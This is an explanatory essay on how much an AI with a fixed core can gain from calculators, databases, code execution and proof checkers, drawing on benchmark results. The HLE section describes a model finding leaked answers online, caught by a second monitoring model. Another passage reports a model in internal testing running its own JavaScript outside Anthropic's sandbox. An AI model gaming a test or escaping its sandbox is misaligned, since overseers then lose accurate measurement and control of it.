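# Can an AI that cannot redesign itself gain much from external tools?

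## The question and the argument

Many forecasts of rapid progress in artificial intelligence assume an AI that designs a better version of itself, which designs a better one in turn. AI systems also gain ability by using external tools. Today's language models search the web, run programs and query databases to do things they could not do reliably, or at all, by themselves. The question is how much an AI could gain if its design stayed fixed and it could only acquire, write and combine tools such as calculators, search engines, proof checkers and specialised programs.

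Long multiplication gives a small example. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, to multiply 127 by 82 and reply with the integer only. The model answered 10314 instead of 10414, though it had made no mistake on any pair of numbers up to 126. If the same model were connected to a calculator, it would write out the multiplication and copy the calculator's result, 10414, into its reply. This would correct the error without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds.

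Such slips accumulate in longer calculations. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) model this by assuming that each single-digit step fails independently with probability p, so a calculation of N steps is correct with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is 1% and N is 100, that probability is about 37%. In their tests, accuracy often fell to nearly zero on the longest problems, although the same AI models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time.

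The strongest models no longer fail at this example when they can write out their reasoning at length. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 scores 14.2% on multiplication with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems, and three of them (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) got every product of numbers up to 20 digits right. Their errors were all in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five models with publicly available weights answered between 149 and 199 of the problems, and mostly failed by running out of room to write. The best models therefore no longer need a calculator for products of this size, but using one still saves a great deal of written reasoning. It also removes errors that are hard to spot, such as GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums,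 which came in the same form as its right ones.

The *core* of an AI system is the part that does its general thinking; in today's systems, that means the trained model and its weights. A *tool* is anything outside the core that the AI can use to get a result, such as a calculator, a database, a program or a narrow AI model. To use a tool, the core writes a *tool call*, a request that another program carries out. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools and runs it in a loop. *Effective capability* is what the core and its tools can do together, and a *fixed-core AI* is one whose core stays the same while everything around it may change. In the multiplication example, effective capability has risen even though the core is no better at arithmetic than before.

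### What "cannot redesign itself" may mean

An AI might be unable to design a better version of itself for different reasons, and how much it can gain from external tools depends on the reason.

An AI may lack the skill to redesign itself. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind that modifies itself needs access to its own source code and must understand its architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. Writing a program that multiplies integers, by contrast, takes a few lines of code and no self-knowledge. So an AI that cannot redesign itself can still make tools, unless it is a poor programmer in general, and even then it can use programs that people have written.

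An AI may also have the skill to redesign itself but no access to its weights. Whether it can build tools then depends on a separate permission to save and run programs somewhere. With that permission, it can build them freely while its weights stay locked on a company's servers, but an AI that can only send text to a user has to wait for someone to supply tools.

A developer or a law may also forbid self-redesign, and the wording of the rule determines which tools the AI can still use. A rule against changing the weights would not restrict calculators or the scaffold. A rule against building AI systems would also stop the AI from training a small specialised model to use as a tool, and a rule against any gain in capability would forbid tools altogether.

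Finally, the core may already be about as good as a general-purpose design can be on its hardware, with no improvements left to find. The system as a whole could still improve, because a dedicated program can outperform even the best possible general-purpose design on the problem it was built for.

If an AI cannot redesign its core because it lacks the skill or the ideas, better research software might eventually help it work out how. That would be a different and probably more dramatic scenario. Isolating what tools contribute therefore requires stipulating that the core stays fixed, whatever the AI learns.

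### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting large gains from tools runs as follows.

1. On many subproblems, a special-purpose program far outperforms a general mind.
2. A general mind can recognise such subproblems, run the right program and use the result.
3. It can obtain or write such programs without understanding its own workings.
4. What matters in the world is what the whole system can do.

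Therefore an AI can gain a great deal while its core stays unchanged.

Sotala, discussing specialised parts of minds, explains why special-purpose programs have an advantage. A problem in general has endlessly many possible solutions, but a specialised method exploits regularities in its own kind of problem and so has far less to search through. Many problems in computer science are intractable in full generality but easy in special cases. For addition, *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports a test with 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that worked alone, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell well below full accuracy as the numbers grew, but the same Gemini model did not when it could run code. Arithmetic is about as favourable a case as exists, though. The premise requires an advantage only on "many" subproblems, and nobody has a short program for some others,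 such as judging whether a research question is worth asking.

A model won't always recognise a subproblem and hand it to a tool. Sato grants that a model with a calculator may have no upper limit to the multiplications it gets right, but notes that it may still misjudge whether to call the calculator, skip it for small numbers, or mishandle the result. In one experiment in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma-3 model never called its calculator under instructions written for another family of models, and the experimenters had to write different ones. The choice of tool also matters. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives GPT-5's accuracy at counting perfect squares as 82.8% without tools, 91.4% with a calculator, 94.8% when it could run code, and only 83.0% with web search, which is poorly suited to the task. These failures of habit and judgement reduce the gain from tools without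 removing it, and a better prompt can fix some of them.

*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) describes a test of toolmaking on 1,100 medical cases. Doctors use standard formulas to score, for instance, how ill a patient is. The model received the case and the formula and wrote a short Python program, which a separate executor ran. The benefit depended on the model's size. With 32 billion parameters (weights), writing a program clearly beat doing the arithmetic directly, but with 7 billion, the difference was too small to tell from zero. So an AI can make tools without knowing anything about its own weights, but how well it makes them depends on the core that it cannot change.

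The last premise is partly a choice of what to measure. If the worry or hope is about what an AI can discover, build or break, the relevant unit is the AI together with its tools, because that is the system that does these things. A bank that loses money to a tool-using AI loses it whether or not the AI's core has improved. Someone could object that the calculator did the multiplication and the AI is no smarter than it was. This is true of the core, and it matters somewhat because tools can be removed. An AI that loses its calculator loses the gain, whereas it would keep a gain in its core.

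Even if all four premises are granted, the word "much" in the conclusion is still vague. The size of the gain depends on how much of the important work breaks down into pieces that programs do well, and on how good the core is at the rest of it. Both have to be measured, because the premises don't determine them.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The argument above supports the *weak claim* that tools can give a fixed-core AI a large gain in effective capability. It does not by itself support the *strong claim* that gains from tools can lead to further gains from tools, so that a fixed-core AI grows more capable at an increasing rate.

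The four premises do not establish the strong claim. A calculator makes an AI better at multiplication but hardly any better at making calculators. For gains to compound, some of the tools must help with tool-making, as a compiler or an automatic testing program does, and they must keep helping enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next useful tool. The weak claim could be true and the strong claim false if an AI acquired a hundred excellent programs, each of which added something, and then levelled off because its core had reached the limit of what it could think to build or manage to coordinate.

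The two claims also need different evidence. Running the same model with and without tools tests the weak claim directly but provides almost no evidence about the strong one. Testing the strong claim would require comparing the tools an AI makes when it can use its earlier tools with those it makes when it can't.

### Where the idea comes from

The fixed-core case differs from the "intelligence explosion" described by the British statistician I. J. Good. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. The central passage is reproduced in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far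 behind. The process is explosive because the machine designed in one round becomes the designer in the next. A fixed-core AI can also design better programs and instruments, but the designer stays the same from round to round.

A few years before Good's essay, the engineer Douglas Engelbart had worked out a plan with the same structure, but with a person as the core. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) treated a trained human being, together with language, methods and physical aids, as a single system to improve. The plan did not try to raise native human intelligence. On this account, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. Engelbart sorted the system's processes into those that happen wholly within the person, those that an artifact carries out without human intervention, and composites of the two. For example, someone may plan a short memo in their head but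 need pencil, paper and several drafts for a complicated one. Something must also call on the right process at the right time, and Engelbart counted this "executive" capability as an essential process too. It corresponds closely to the premise about recognising subproblems and handing them over. Engelbart also wanted the researchers to use their own inventions in making the next ones, which is an early form of the strong claim.

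Sotala brings the idea to AI. Among the advantages that a digital mind might have over humans, Sotala lists three that come from self-improvement:

- Improving algorithms. A mind finds a slow or wasteful procedure in itself and replaces it. The potential is large: on one production-planning benchmark, performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, of which better hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.
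- Designing new mental modules, where a module is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information.
- Modifying the motivational system, for example to eliminate boredom and fatigue, at the risk that the mind damages its own goals.

Sotala lists new modules separately from better algorithms, which matters here because a mind can grow by adding modules without revising the parts it already has. Sotala expects a module that specialises in making modules to have a disproportionate effect. Humans are a partial precedent, since they have used technology and social organisation to develop more advanced technology while, in Sotala's words, "the core of the human brain has remained the same."

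### A module inside the mind and a tool outside it

Sotala's modules are nonetheless changes to the mind, and a fixed-core AI cannot make them. The case for specialisation applies to tools as well as modules, but the two connect differently to the rest of the system, as Mohsenvand's work on arithmetic illustrates. Mohsenvand trained an adapter, a set of extra weights amounting to 1.2% of the model, to teach a small language model the single steps of pencil-and-paper arithmetic instead of giving it a calculator. Of the 2,446 situations possible in these procedures, the model handled 12 correctly without the adapter and all of them with it. The network with the adapter produces every digit of the result itself, although ordinary software still keeps the worksheet and moves the model's view across it.

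Building the skill into the network with an early version of the adapter cut the model's score on an instruction-following test by 16.4 percentage points, even though it hardly changed how well the model predicted ordinary text. To fix this, Mohsenvand added a switch that turns the adapter off and restores the original model exactly. An external calculator cannot do this damage because it leaves the weights unchanged. It can cause milder problems, though, and Sato cites evidence that a model's uncertainty rises sharply just after a tool's output arrives.

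Whether something is a module or a tool depends on where it attaches. If a large model sends its sums to Mohsenvand's small one and reads back the answers, the small model and its adapter are a tool, and the large model's core has not changed. This widens what a fixed-core AI can do, since it may train specialised networks as long as it does not change its own.

An external tool cannot provide some of what a built-in module could. Sotala discusses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a "codic cortex", which would perceive program code as the visual cortex perceives scenes. Just as we see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, a mind with a codic cortex would perceive two differently written programs for the same sequence of numbers as the same piece of code. An external tool can run both programs on a thousand inputs and report that the outputs agree, and that report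 may well be more trustworthy than a perception. But the core only gets the report if it first suspects that the two programs might be the same and thinks to check.

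## How a tool adds to what a fixed core can do

By calling a tool, a fixed core can get exact results for calculations it would otherwise get wrong, knowledge that is not in its weights, or a reliable check on whether an answer is right.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks what 6,153 machines cost at $74,829 each. The scaffold has already added a description of each available tool, and the format for calling it, to the model's instructions. The exchange then runs as follows:

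1. The core writes a request in the agreed format, such as "Calculate(74829 * 6153)". It produces this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, like any other text.
2. The scaffold recognises the request, pauses the core and passes the expression to the calculator.
3. The calculator returns 460422837, and the scaffold appends this number to the text that the core has in front of it.
4. The core resumes. The product is now part of its input, so it can copy the number into its reply: "The machines would cost $460,422,837."

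The format in the first step follows an example in Google Research's *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)*. A tool affects the core only through what the scaffold puts into the context window, the material a model can take into account at one time.

In the chat version of Mohsenvand's small arithmetic model, a call is a block of text with one expression on each line. Generation stops when the block closes, the scaffold adds one line of results per expression, and generation resumes. The model may make two calls per reply, but other systems make many more. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, trained a model to run code early and often. On one hard competition problem, it made a median of 13 calls per attempt, and more than 20 in a quarter of its attempts.

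The core has to do fairly little to make a single tool call. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) break a database lookup into steps. Asked where an invented person named Thierry de Sienne was born, the model has to recognize that the question is about a birthplace, write the matching query and copy the name into it. When the database returns "Germany", the model copies that into its answer. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs no more than eight layers to do all of this. Their proof assumes questions with fixed wording, while real users phrase questions in many ways. Still, most of the work is recognition and copying, which language models do well.

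Models don't use tools perfectly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code in the addition test in *AI-rithmetic*, it still made some errors because it either did not use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

A core also has to know how to call tools, which early systems taught in different ways. In PAL (program-aided language models, 2022), examples in the prompt showed the model how to write its reasoning as a Python program, which an interpreter then ran. Toolformer (2023) instead changed the model's weights, by training it on text with tool calls inserted wherever the result made the next words easier to predict. Only the first method leaves the core unchanged, but it is less reliable. With four examples in the prompt, Mohsenvand's base model called its arithmetic tool in 81% of the cases that needed it, compared with 99% after further training. Developers now usually train models to use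 tools before release, so a fixed-core AI would start with the skill and need only a description of each new tool.

### Exact computation

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit products, because each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other. If every product has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the rest, all 400 are right about 67% of the time. At 99% per product, this falls to about 2%. The full calculation takes more than 400 steps, because the products also have to be added. Mohsenvand's written procedure takes 56 steps for 74,829 × 6,153, which involves only 20 single-digit products.

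The same formula shows how long a calculation can be before the chance of finishing it without a mistake drops to one half.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that 400 steps are all right | Steps at which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 67% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 96% | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets a model complete a calculation about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that once accuracy per step is high, small further improvements let a model working alone complete much longer tasks. A calculator's error rate is so close to zero that the length of the calculation hardly matters. The core only has to copy up to 40 digits into the call and up to 40 out of the result.

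The formula simplifies by assuming that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports that the accuracy of language models changes during a long task and that they may correct earlier mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* finds that one kind of error in addition does fit the formula. It occurs at "close carries", where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry. Another common error is to shift one of the numbers sideways by a few places, which ruins the whole answer at once. These two kinds account for 87.9% of the mistakes made by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those made by GPT-5.

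Wrong answers can also look right. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, the largest three digits by four. One of the models, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Models from other families did not show this parity pattern, and its cause is unknown. A reader who checked only whether an answer looked plausible would miss most of these errors.

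Larger models are much better at this, provided that they can write out their working. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that without written working, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even the leading models fail at five-digit ones. Models that can write out their working have improved quickly. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025), no model could multiply two nine-digit numbers in May 2025, but by June 2026 three models got every problem right. The best models now manage 20-digit products as well, as described in the previous section.

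For those models, a calculator mainly saves money and adds certainty. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* found that the reasoning models of 2025 used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, such a calculation would cost between 25 cents and $1.50, while a calculator call of a few dozen tokens costs a fraction of a cent. Newer models may need fewer tokens, but writing out a calculation still costs more as the numbers get longer.

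Mohsenvand proves that a finite set of tests can show whether a network will do pencil-and-paper arithmetic correctly on numbers of every length, provided that the software that moves the network across the page is also correct. Each step needs only a few digits and a carry, so the number of different situations that can arise is finite (2,446 in Mohsenvand's procedures). If the network sees nothing else, it is right on every length if and only if it is right in each situation that comes up. In written reasoning, each step may depend on everything before it, and Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is then enough. For any such set, one can construct a model that passes every test and fails on a longer problem. This does not show that any real model would fail in this way, but in Mohsenvand's comparison GPT-6.1 Sol added every pair of 100-digit numbers correctly but got two of the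 20 sums of 300-digit numbers wrong.

An ordinary calculator program has the same advantage as Mohsenvand's network and is far faster. Mohsenvand estimates that the network needs about 6.5 seconds on a laptop to multiply 123,456 by 654,321, which the laptop's processor can do directly in around a billionth of a second.

The speed comes from exploiting the structure of the problem, and the production-planning benchmark that Sotala cites shows how much this can matter. A factory can divide its materials and machine time among its products in infinitely many ways. But if costs, profits and resource use all grow in proportion to the amounts made, at least one best plan lies at a corner of the range of possible plans. A program can therefore move from corner to corner and skip the plans in between.

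Sotala takes the figures from a 2010 report by PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers. With a 43-million-fold speed-up, a job that took one minute in 2003 would have taken about 82 years in 1988. Better hardware alone would have cut this to about 30 days, and the 43,000-fold gain from better algorithms alone would have cut it to about 17 hours. Sotala also mentions a roughly 30,000-fold algorithmic gain between 1991 and 2008 for mixed integer programming, which covers planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. These are striking successes in fields where researchers found a lot of structure to exploit, so they are weak evidence about problems where nobody has found any.

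Sotala gives these figures for minds that rewrite their own algorithms, but a fixed-core AI gets the same speed-up when the algorithm is in a tool. If it sends this year's solver the same planning problem it sent last year's, it gets the answer sooner. The AI therefore benefits from other people's improvements to the tool, even if it contributes nothing to them.

### Memory and knowledge

A model's weights can hold only so much. Houliston and colleagues make this precise by treating a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany". A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. If it is to store any possible set of facts, it needs a different setting for each set, which gives the bound

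P ≥ (N / b) × (sum over the attributes of log₂ of the number of possible values),

where N is the number of names. The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts.

Their experiments used invented people with a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). By the formula, each person requires about 31 bits. Houliston and colleagues cite evidence that trained language models store only around 2 bits per parameter in practice, so each person would take up about 16 parameters. Storing these four facts for a billion people would take about 16 billion parameters.

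The bound assumes that any combination of values might occur and that the model must recall every value correctly. Real facts follow patterns, which a model can use to save space. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family share most of their details, smaller models could learn the same number of facts. They think the required size still grows in proportion to the number of facts that a model can't infer from the others.

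The second theorem proves that some transformer with at most eight layers can answer every question correctly by querying a database. Its number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on how many names or values the database contains. The theorem assumes that the database is correct and that the questions follow fixed templates and fit into the context window. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The facts still take up space, but on a disk, where space is much cheaper.

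Houliston and colleagues then trained very small models, of between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, to see whether training finds them. Models that memorised needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. Models with a database stopped needing more parameters at around 1,000 facts. Below that number, they tended to memorise the answers even though they had the database, and did badly on databases they had not seen. Above it, they learned to write queries that also worked on new databases.

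Memorising new facts can damage what a model already knows. In a further experiment with existing models of up to 8 billion parameters, teaching them as many as 50,000 new facts lowered their scores on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and the smaller models' scores fell most. Teaching the same models to query a database left their scores almost unchanged, and it took fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts to make looking them up worthwhile.

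Both kinds of training changed the weights, so neither experiment used a strictly fixed core. But a core that can already write queries needs no more training when the database grows. A fixed-core AI also has a more basic reason to keep a store outside its weights: however large they are, they never take in new information. The AI can learn about yesterday's news, a customer's files or the result of its own last experiment only from its context window, and when the window is full, it loses whatever it has not stored elsewhere.

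Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can use such a store. When a long programming job overfills the context window, the model usually writes a summary and continues from that. OpenAI explains that each summary may leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next. The earlier windows also remain searchable, so the model can find a requirement or a test result that it never wrote down. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. It matters most on very long jobs, since the model already handles a single window well. Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving details from texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens.

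What the core learned in training can influence its thinking without any request, but a note in a store of this kind, like any other tool's output, helps only if the core requests it. If the answer depends on connecting two documents, the core needs both in its context window, or at least good notes on them.

### Problems out of reach without tools

Lin and Xu set out to prove that tools let a core do things it could not do alone, and don't merely make it faster and more accurate at things it could already do, as a sceptic might argue. They compare the same language model with and without a tool, so the core does not change.

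The paper's first theorem compares the responses a model can produce with and without the tool. Almost any text has some tiny probability of coming out of a language model, so the comparison counts only responses whose probability is at least some threshold ε. These responses make up the empirical support. According to the theorem, for some ε and some family of problems, the empirical support of the model with the tool includes every response in that of the model alone, and at least one more.

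The proof uses a *random oracle*, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new query and the same string whenever that query is repeated. Suppose that solving a problem requires one of these strings. A model with the oracle as a tool can get the string by querying it, but a model without the tool has to guess, which multiplies its chance of success by 2^(−m), or about one in a million for m = 20. If the string is long enough, the chance of success without the tool falls below any threshold.

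This is a good description of tools that hold information the core can't get any other way, such as a private database or a thermometer. But a calculator is not an oracle, because the core could do the same calculations with pencil and paper, given enough time. The larger set also may not contain all of the smaller one. Lin and Xu argue that it does, because a model with a tool can always ignore it and so can still produce everything it could before. That shows only that each old response keeps some probability, which might now be below ε. Real models don't always ignore a tool when they should. Of the 512 hard problems in Lin and Xu's tests, 1.8% were solved by the model without tools but not by the model with them. The tool-using model had also been trained further, so the tests did not isolate the effect of adding a tool.

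The second theorem fits calculators and programs better, because it gives each system a limited number of tokens. It covers methods that take more steps to write out as the problem grows, but that a program of roughly constant length can carry out. A program of a few dozen tokens can check every number up to ten million, but a model that wrote out each check would need millions of lines. Lin and Xu conclude that for any token limit, once the problem is large enough, the model can carry out the method only with the tool.

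The token budget includes everything that passes between the core and the tool, so the data must stay out of the conversation too. A system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients, which the program would have to read from a file. The theorem also doesn't count running time. A three-line program that tries every possible 256-bit password fits within the budget but would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. For problems like that, a tool saves tokens but takes too much computing time, so the core needs to find a better method.

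External tools can let any core with a limited context window, which includes every current model, solve problems it could not solve alone. Only tests can show how many of those problems are useful.

### Checking

The core can also use tools to check whether it has succeeded. This helps most when solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as mathematical proofs often are. A proof checker such as Lean takes a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules.

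Suppose a core finds a valid proof of some theorem in 2% of its attempts, and the checker never errs. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 64% for 50 attempts and about 98% for 200. Without the checker, the core would have 200 attempted proofs, about four of them valid, and no reliable way to tell which. One picked at random would be valid 2% of the time. The core is equally good at finding proofs in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the ability to discard failures.

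This works only if the attempts are independent, and attempts by a single core may not be. A 2% success rate could mean that the core has a 2% chance of proving each theorem, or that it always proves 2% of theorems and never proves the others. In the second case, 200 attempts are no better than one. Real cores presumably fall somewhere in between, so repeated attempts help less than the formula would give, and they don't help on problems where the core lacks the necessary idea.

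The checker also has to be very reliable. If 2% of the core's proofs are valid and the checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a hundred, about a third of the accepted proofs will be invalid. If only 0.1% are valid, about nine in ten of the accepted proofs will be invalid. Harder problems therefore need a better checker, which is why formal proof is a favourable case. Even there, the checker only establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, which the core may have written incorrectly.

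AI systems have used this method to settle open problems. Bolton and colleagues give the example of some conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős, citing a 2026 paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues on AI-driven search for formal proofs. In such a search, the computer rejects failed attempts, so the system can make many without taking any mathematician's time.

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose don't have this advantage. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians, and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. If a specialist has to read every attempt, 200 attempts per problem are not feasible.

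Using a tool to check answers also reduces how much the core must memorise. *T1* (2025) considers a model that has to judge whether a + b = c. According to its theorem, the information the weights must memorise grows at least as fast as M³, where M is the size of the range of numbers, but falls to zero if a tool does the check. The M³ bound applies to a learner that memorises a table of sums. A model that has learned the rule for addition could memorise far less, so the theorem is most relevant to small models, which often haven't learned the rule.

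Many useful checks are weaker than a formal proof. For instance, Mohsenvand's algebra software tests a solution by substituting it into the original equation. It rejected all 200 wrong solutions Mohsenvand planted, but it can't detect a missing solution. To check an expanded product of brackets, the software compares the original and expanded forms at x = 1. This catches any single wrong coefficient but misses errors that cancel out.

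A core can also use partial checks to decide what to try next. Lin and Xu describe a model that guessed from a simple case that the answer to a problem was √3. It ran code to test the guess on other cases, and looked for a proof only after the guess held up. The numerical tests didn't prove the answer, but they helped the core choose which statement to try to prove.

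## How much the same model gains from tools in tests

Developers often publish a new model's scores on the same test with and without tools, which gives direct evidence on the weak claim. Chance and other changes in the test's settings can also affect the difference between the two scores, and developers choose which tests to run both ways.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Subject experts wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which cover dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page by the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, every question has one clear answer that is easy to verify but that a quick internet search won't find. A search engine therefore helps less on HLE than on an ordinary quiz.

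Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published most of the scores below in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 in June and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Fable and Mythos models with the same number have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. The DeepSeek scores come from the developer's own model card, as recorded in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

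| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
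| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

Every model did better with tools. Fable 5.1 answered about 100 more of the 2,500 questions correctly, and DeepSeek's model about 430 more. These are net gains, so there may be some questions that a model got right only without tools.

In the runs with tools, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 could search the web, open pages, run code and call tools from within their programs, with a budget of a million tokens per question. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on the benchmark, gives Mythos Preview's limit as three million tokens, with a summary of the earlier text every 50,000 tokens to free up space. Some of Mythos Preview's larger gain may therefore come from the extra budget. The DeepSeek card doesn't list the tools its model used.

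A model with web access might find the exam's answers instead of working them out. To prevent this, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE, both in search results and when the model tried to open a page. A second Claude model then read every transcript and flagged any that seemed to have taken an answer from such a source, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. Anthropic (2026) later ran an improved version of this check on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, which caught three more cases and lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. Leaks that the check can detect therefore have very little effect on the score, but it may miss others.

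For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also restricted the tool that opens web pages, so that it could only open addresses that had already come up in the conversation, for example in search results. In internal testing, a model that could open any address was able to send its own JavaScript to public web services, which ran the code outside Anthropic's sandbox.

Scores from different evaluators are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 53%, while Anthropic's September card reports 57.8% without tools and 63.8% with them for the same weights. This may be partly because Fable 5's safeguards interfered with 9% of the tasks. Even Anthropic's own figures for these weights changed by about a point between June and September. A gain of four to eight points is therefore meaningful only when one evaluator ran both tests.

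### Reading charts and building shapes

Tools help far more when a task needs precise measurement. Chartography, a test by the company Surge AI, has 100 tasks on specialised charts such as wind roses, survival curves and contour maps. Experts set the range of acceptable answers for each chart. Fable 5.1's score rose from 42.6% to 86.2% when Anthropic gave it a tool for cropping images and a place to run code. With these tools, a model can enlarge the relevant part of a chart, find the exact position of a line and use the marks on the axes to convert that position into a value. Anthropic also found that using tools can be much cheaper than having the model think for longer about the image.

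In BenchCAD, a model sees pictures of a machine part from several sides and must write a program that builds the part in 3D. The score is the volume the model's shape shares with the correct one, divided by the volume the two shapes cover together. Fable 5.1 scored 43.7% without tools and 84.3% with them. With tools, it can run its program, look at the resulting shape and fix the program before submitting it.

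On other tests, models gained hardly anything from tools. On 49 research-level mathematics problems from ArXivMath, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them, averaged over four attempts at each problem, a difference of five correct answers in 196 attempts. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them.

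GDP.pdf also shows how much a measured gain can depend on the score without tools. In June, Anthropic reported that tools raised Mythos 5's score from 72.7% to 87.6%. In September, the figures for the same weights were 82.7% and 87.1%. The gain fell from 14.9 points to 4.4, mostly because the score without tools rose. If a developer gets too low a score without tools because it ran that test carelessly, its tools will look more useful than they are.

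Some tests can't measure the gain from tools because their tasks are impossible without them. AutomationBench places a model in a simulated company with 47 apps and checks whether, for example, it made the right changes to the customer records. A model that can only write text can't change any records, so it would fail every such task however intelligent it was. In one sense the tools account for the whole score, but so does the model, since the apps do nothing useful by themselves.

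### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten points on one test may be worth much more than ten points on another. To put such gains on a common scale, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the *compute-equivalent gain*: how much more training compute would have raised performance as much as a given enhancement did. The calculation has four steps:

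1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that second level.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Both training runs should use their compute as efficiently as possible, since otherwise the ratio would partly reflect waste.

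Their first example is Toolformer, the model from the previous section that learned to insert tool calls into its text. It had 6.7 billion parameters and could use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. With these tools, it did better than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no tools, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train. If Toolformer had only matched GPT-3, C′ would be 20 times C and the gain would be 20. Toolformer did better, so a model without tools would need even more compute to match it, and the gain is above 20.

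This reasoning assumes that GPT-3's performance is typical of a model trained with 20 times the compute. If GPT-3 was trained inefficiently, a better-trained model could have matched Toolformer with less compute, and the true gain would be smaller. The result also depends on the task. On general question answering, Toolformer beat OPT, a model that took about seven times as much compute, which shows only that the gain there was more than sevenfold.

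Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results for five kinds of enhancement: tools, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. Most enhancements improved performance more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a 20-fold increase would have. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

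| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | more than 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | the same |
| WebGPT, which answers questions with a web browser | more than 13 on one test | about 0.01% | the same |
| Looking up similar text while writing | more than 43 on one dataset, less on others | under 3.3% | up to 1.1 times |
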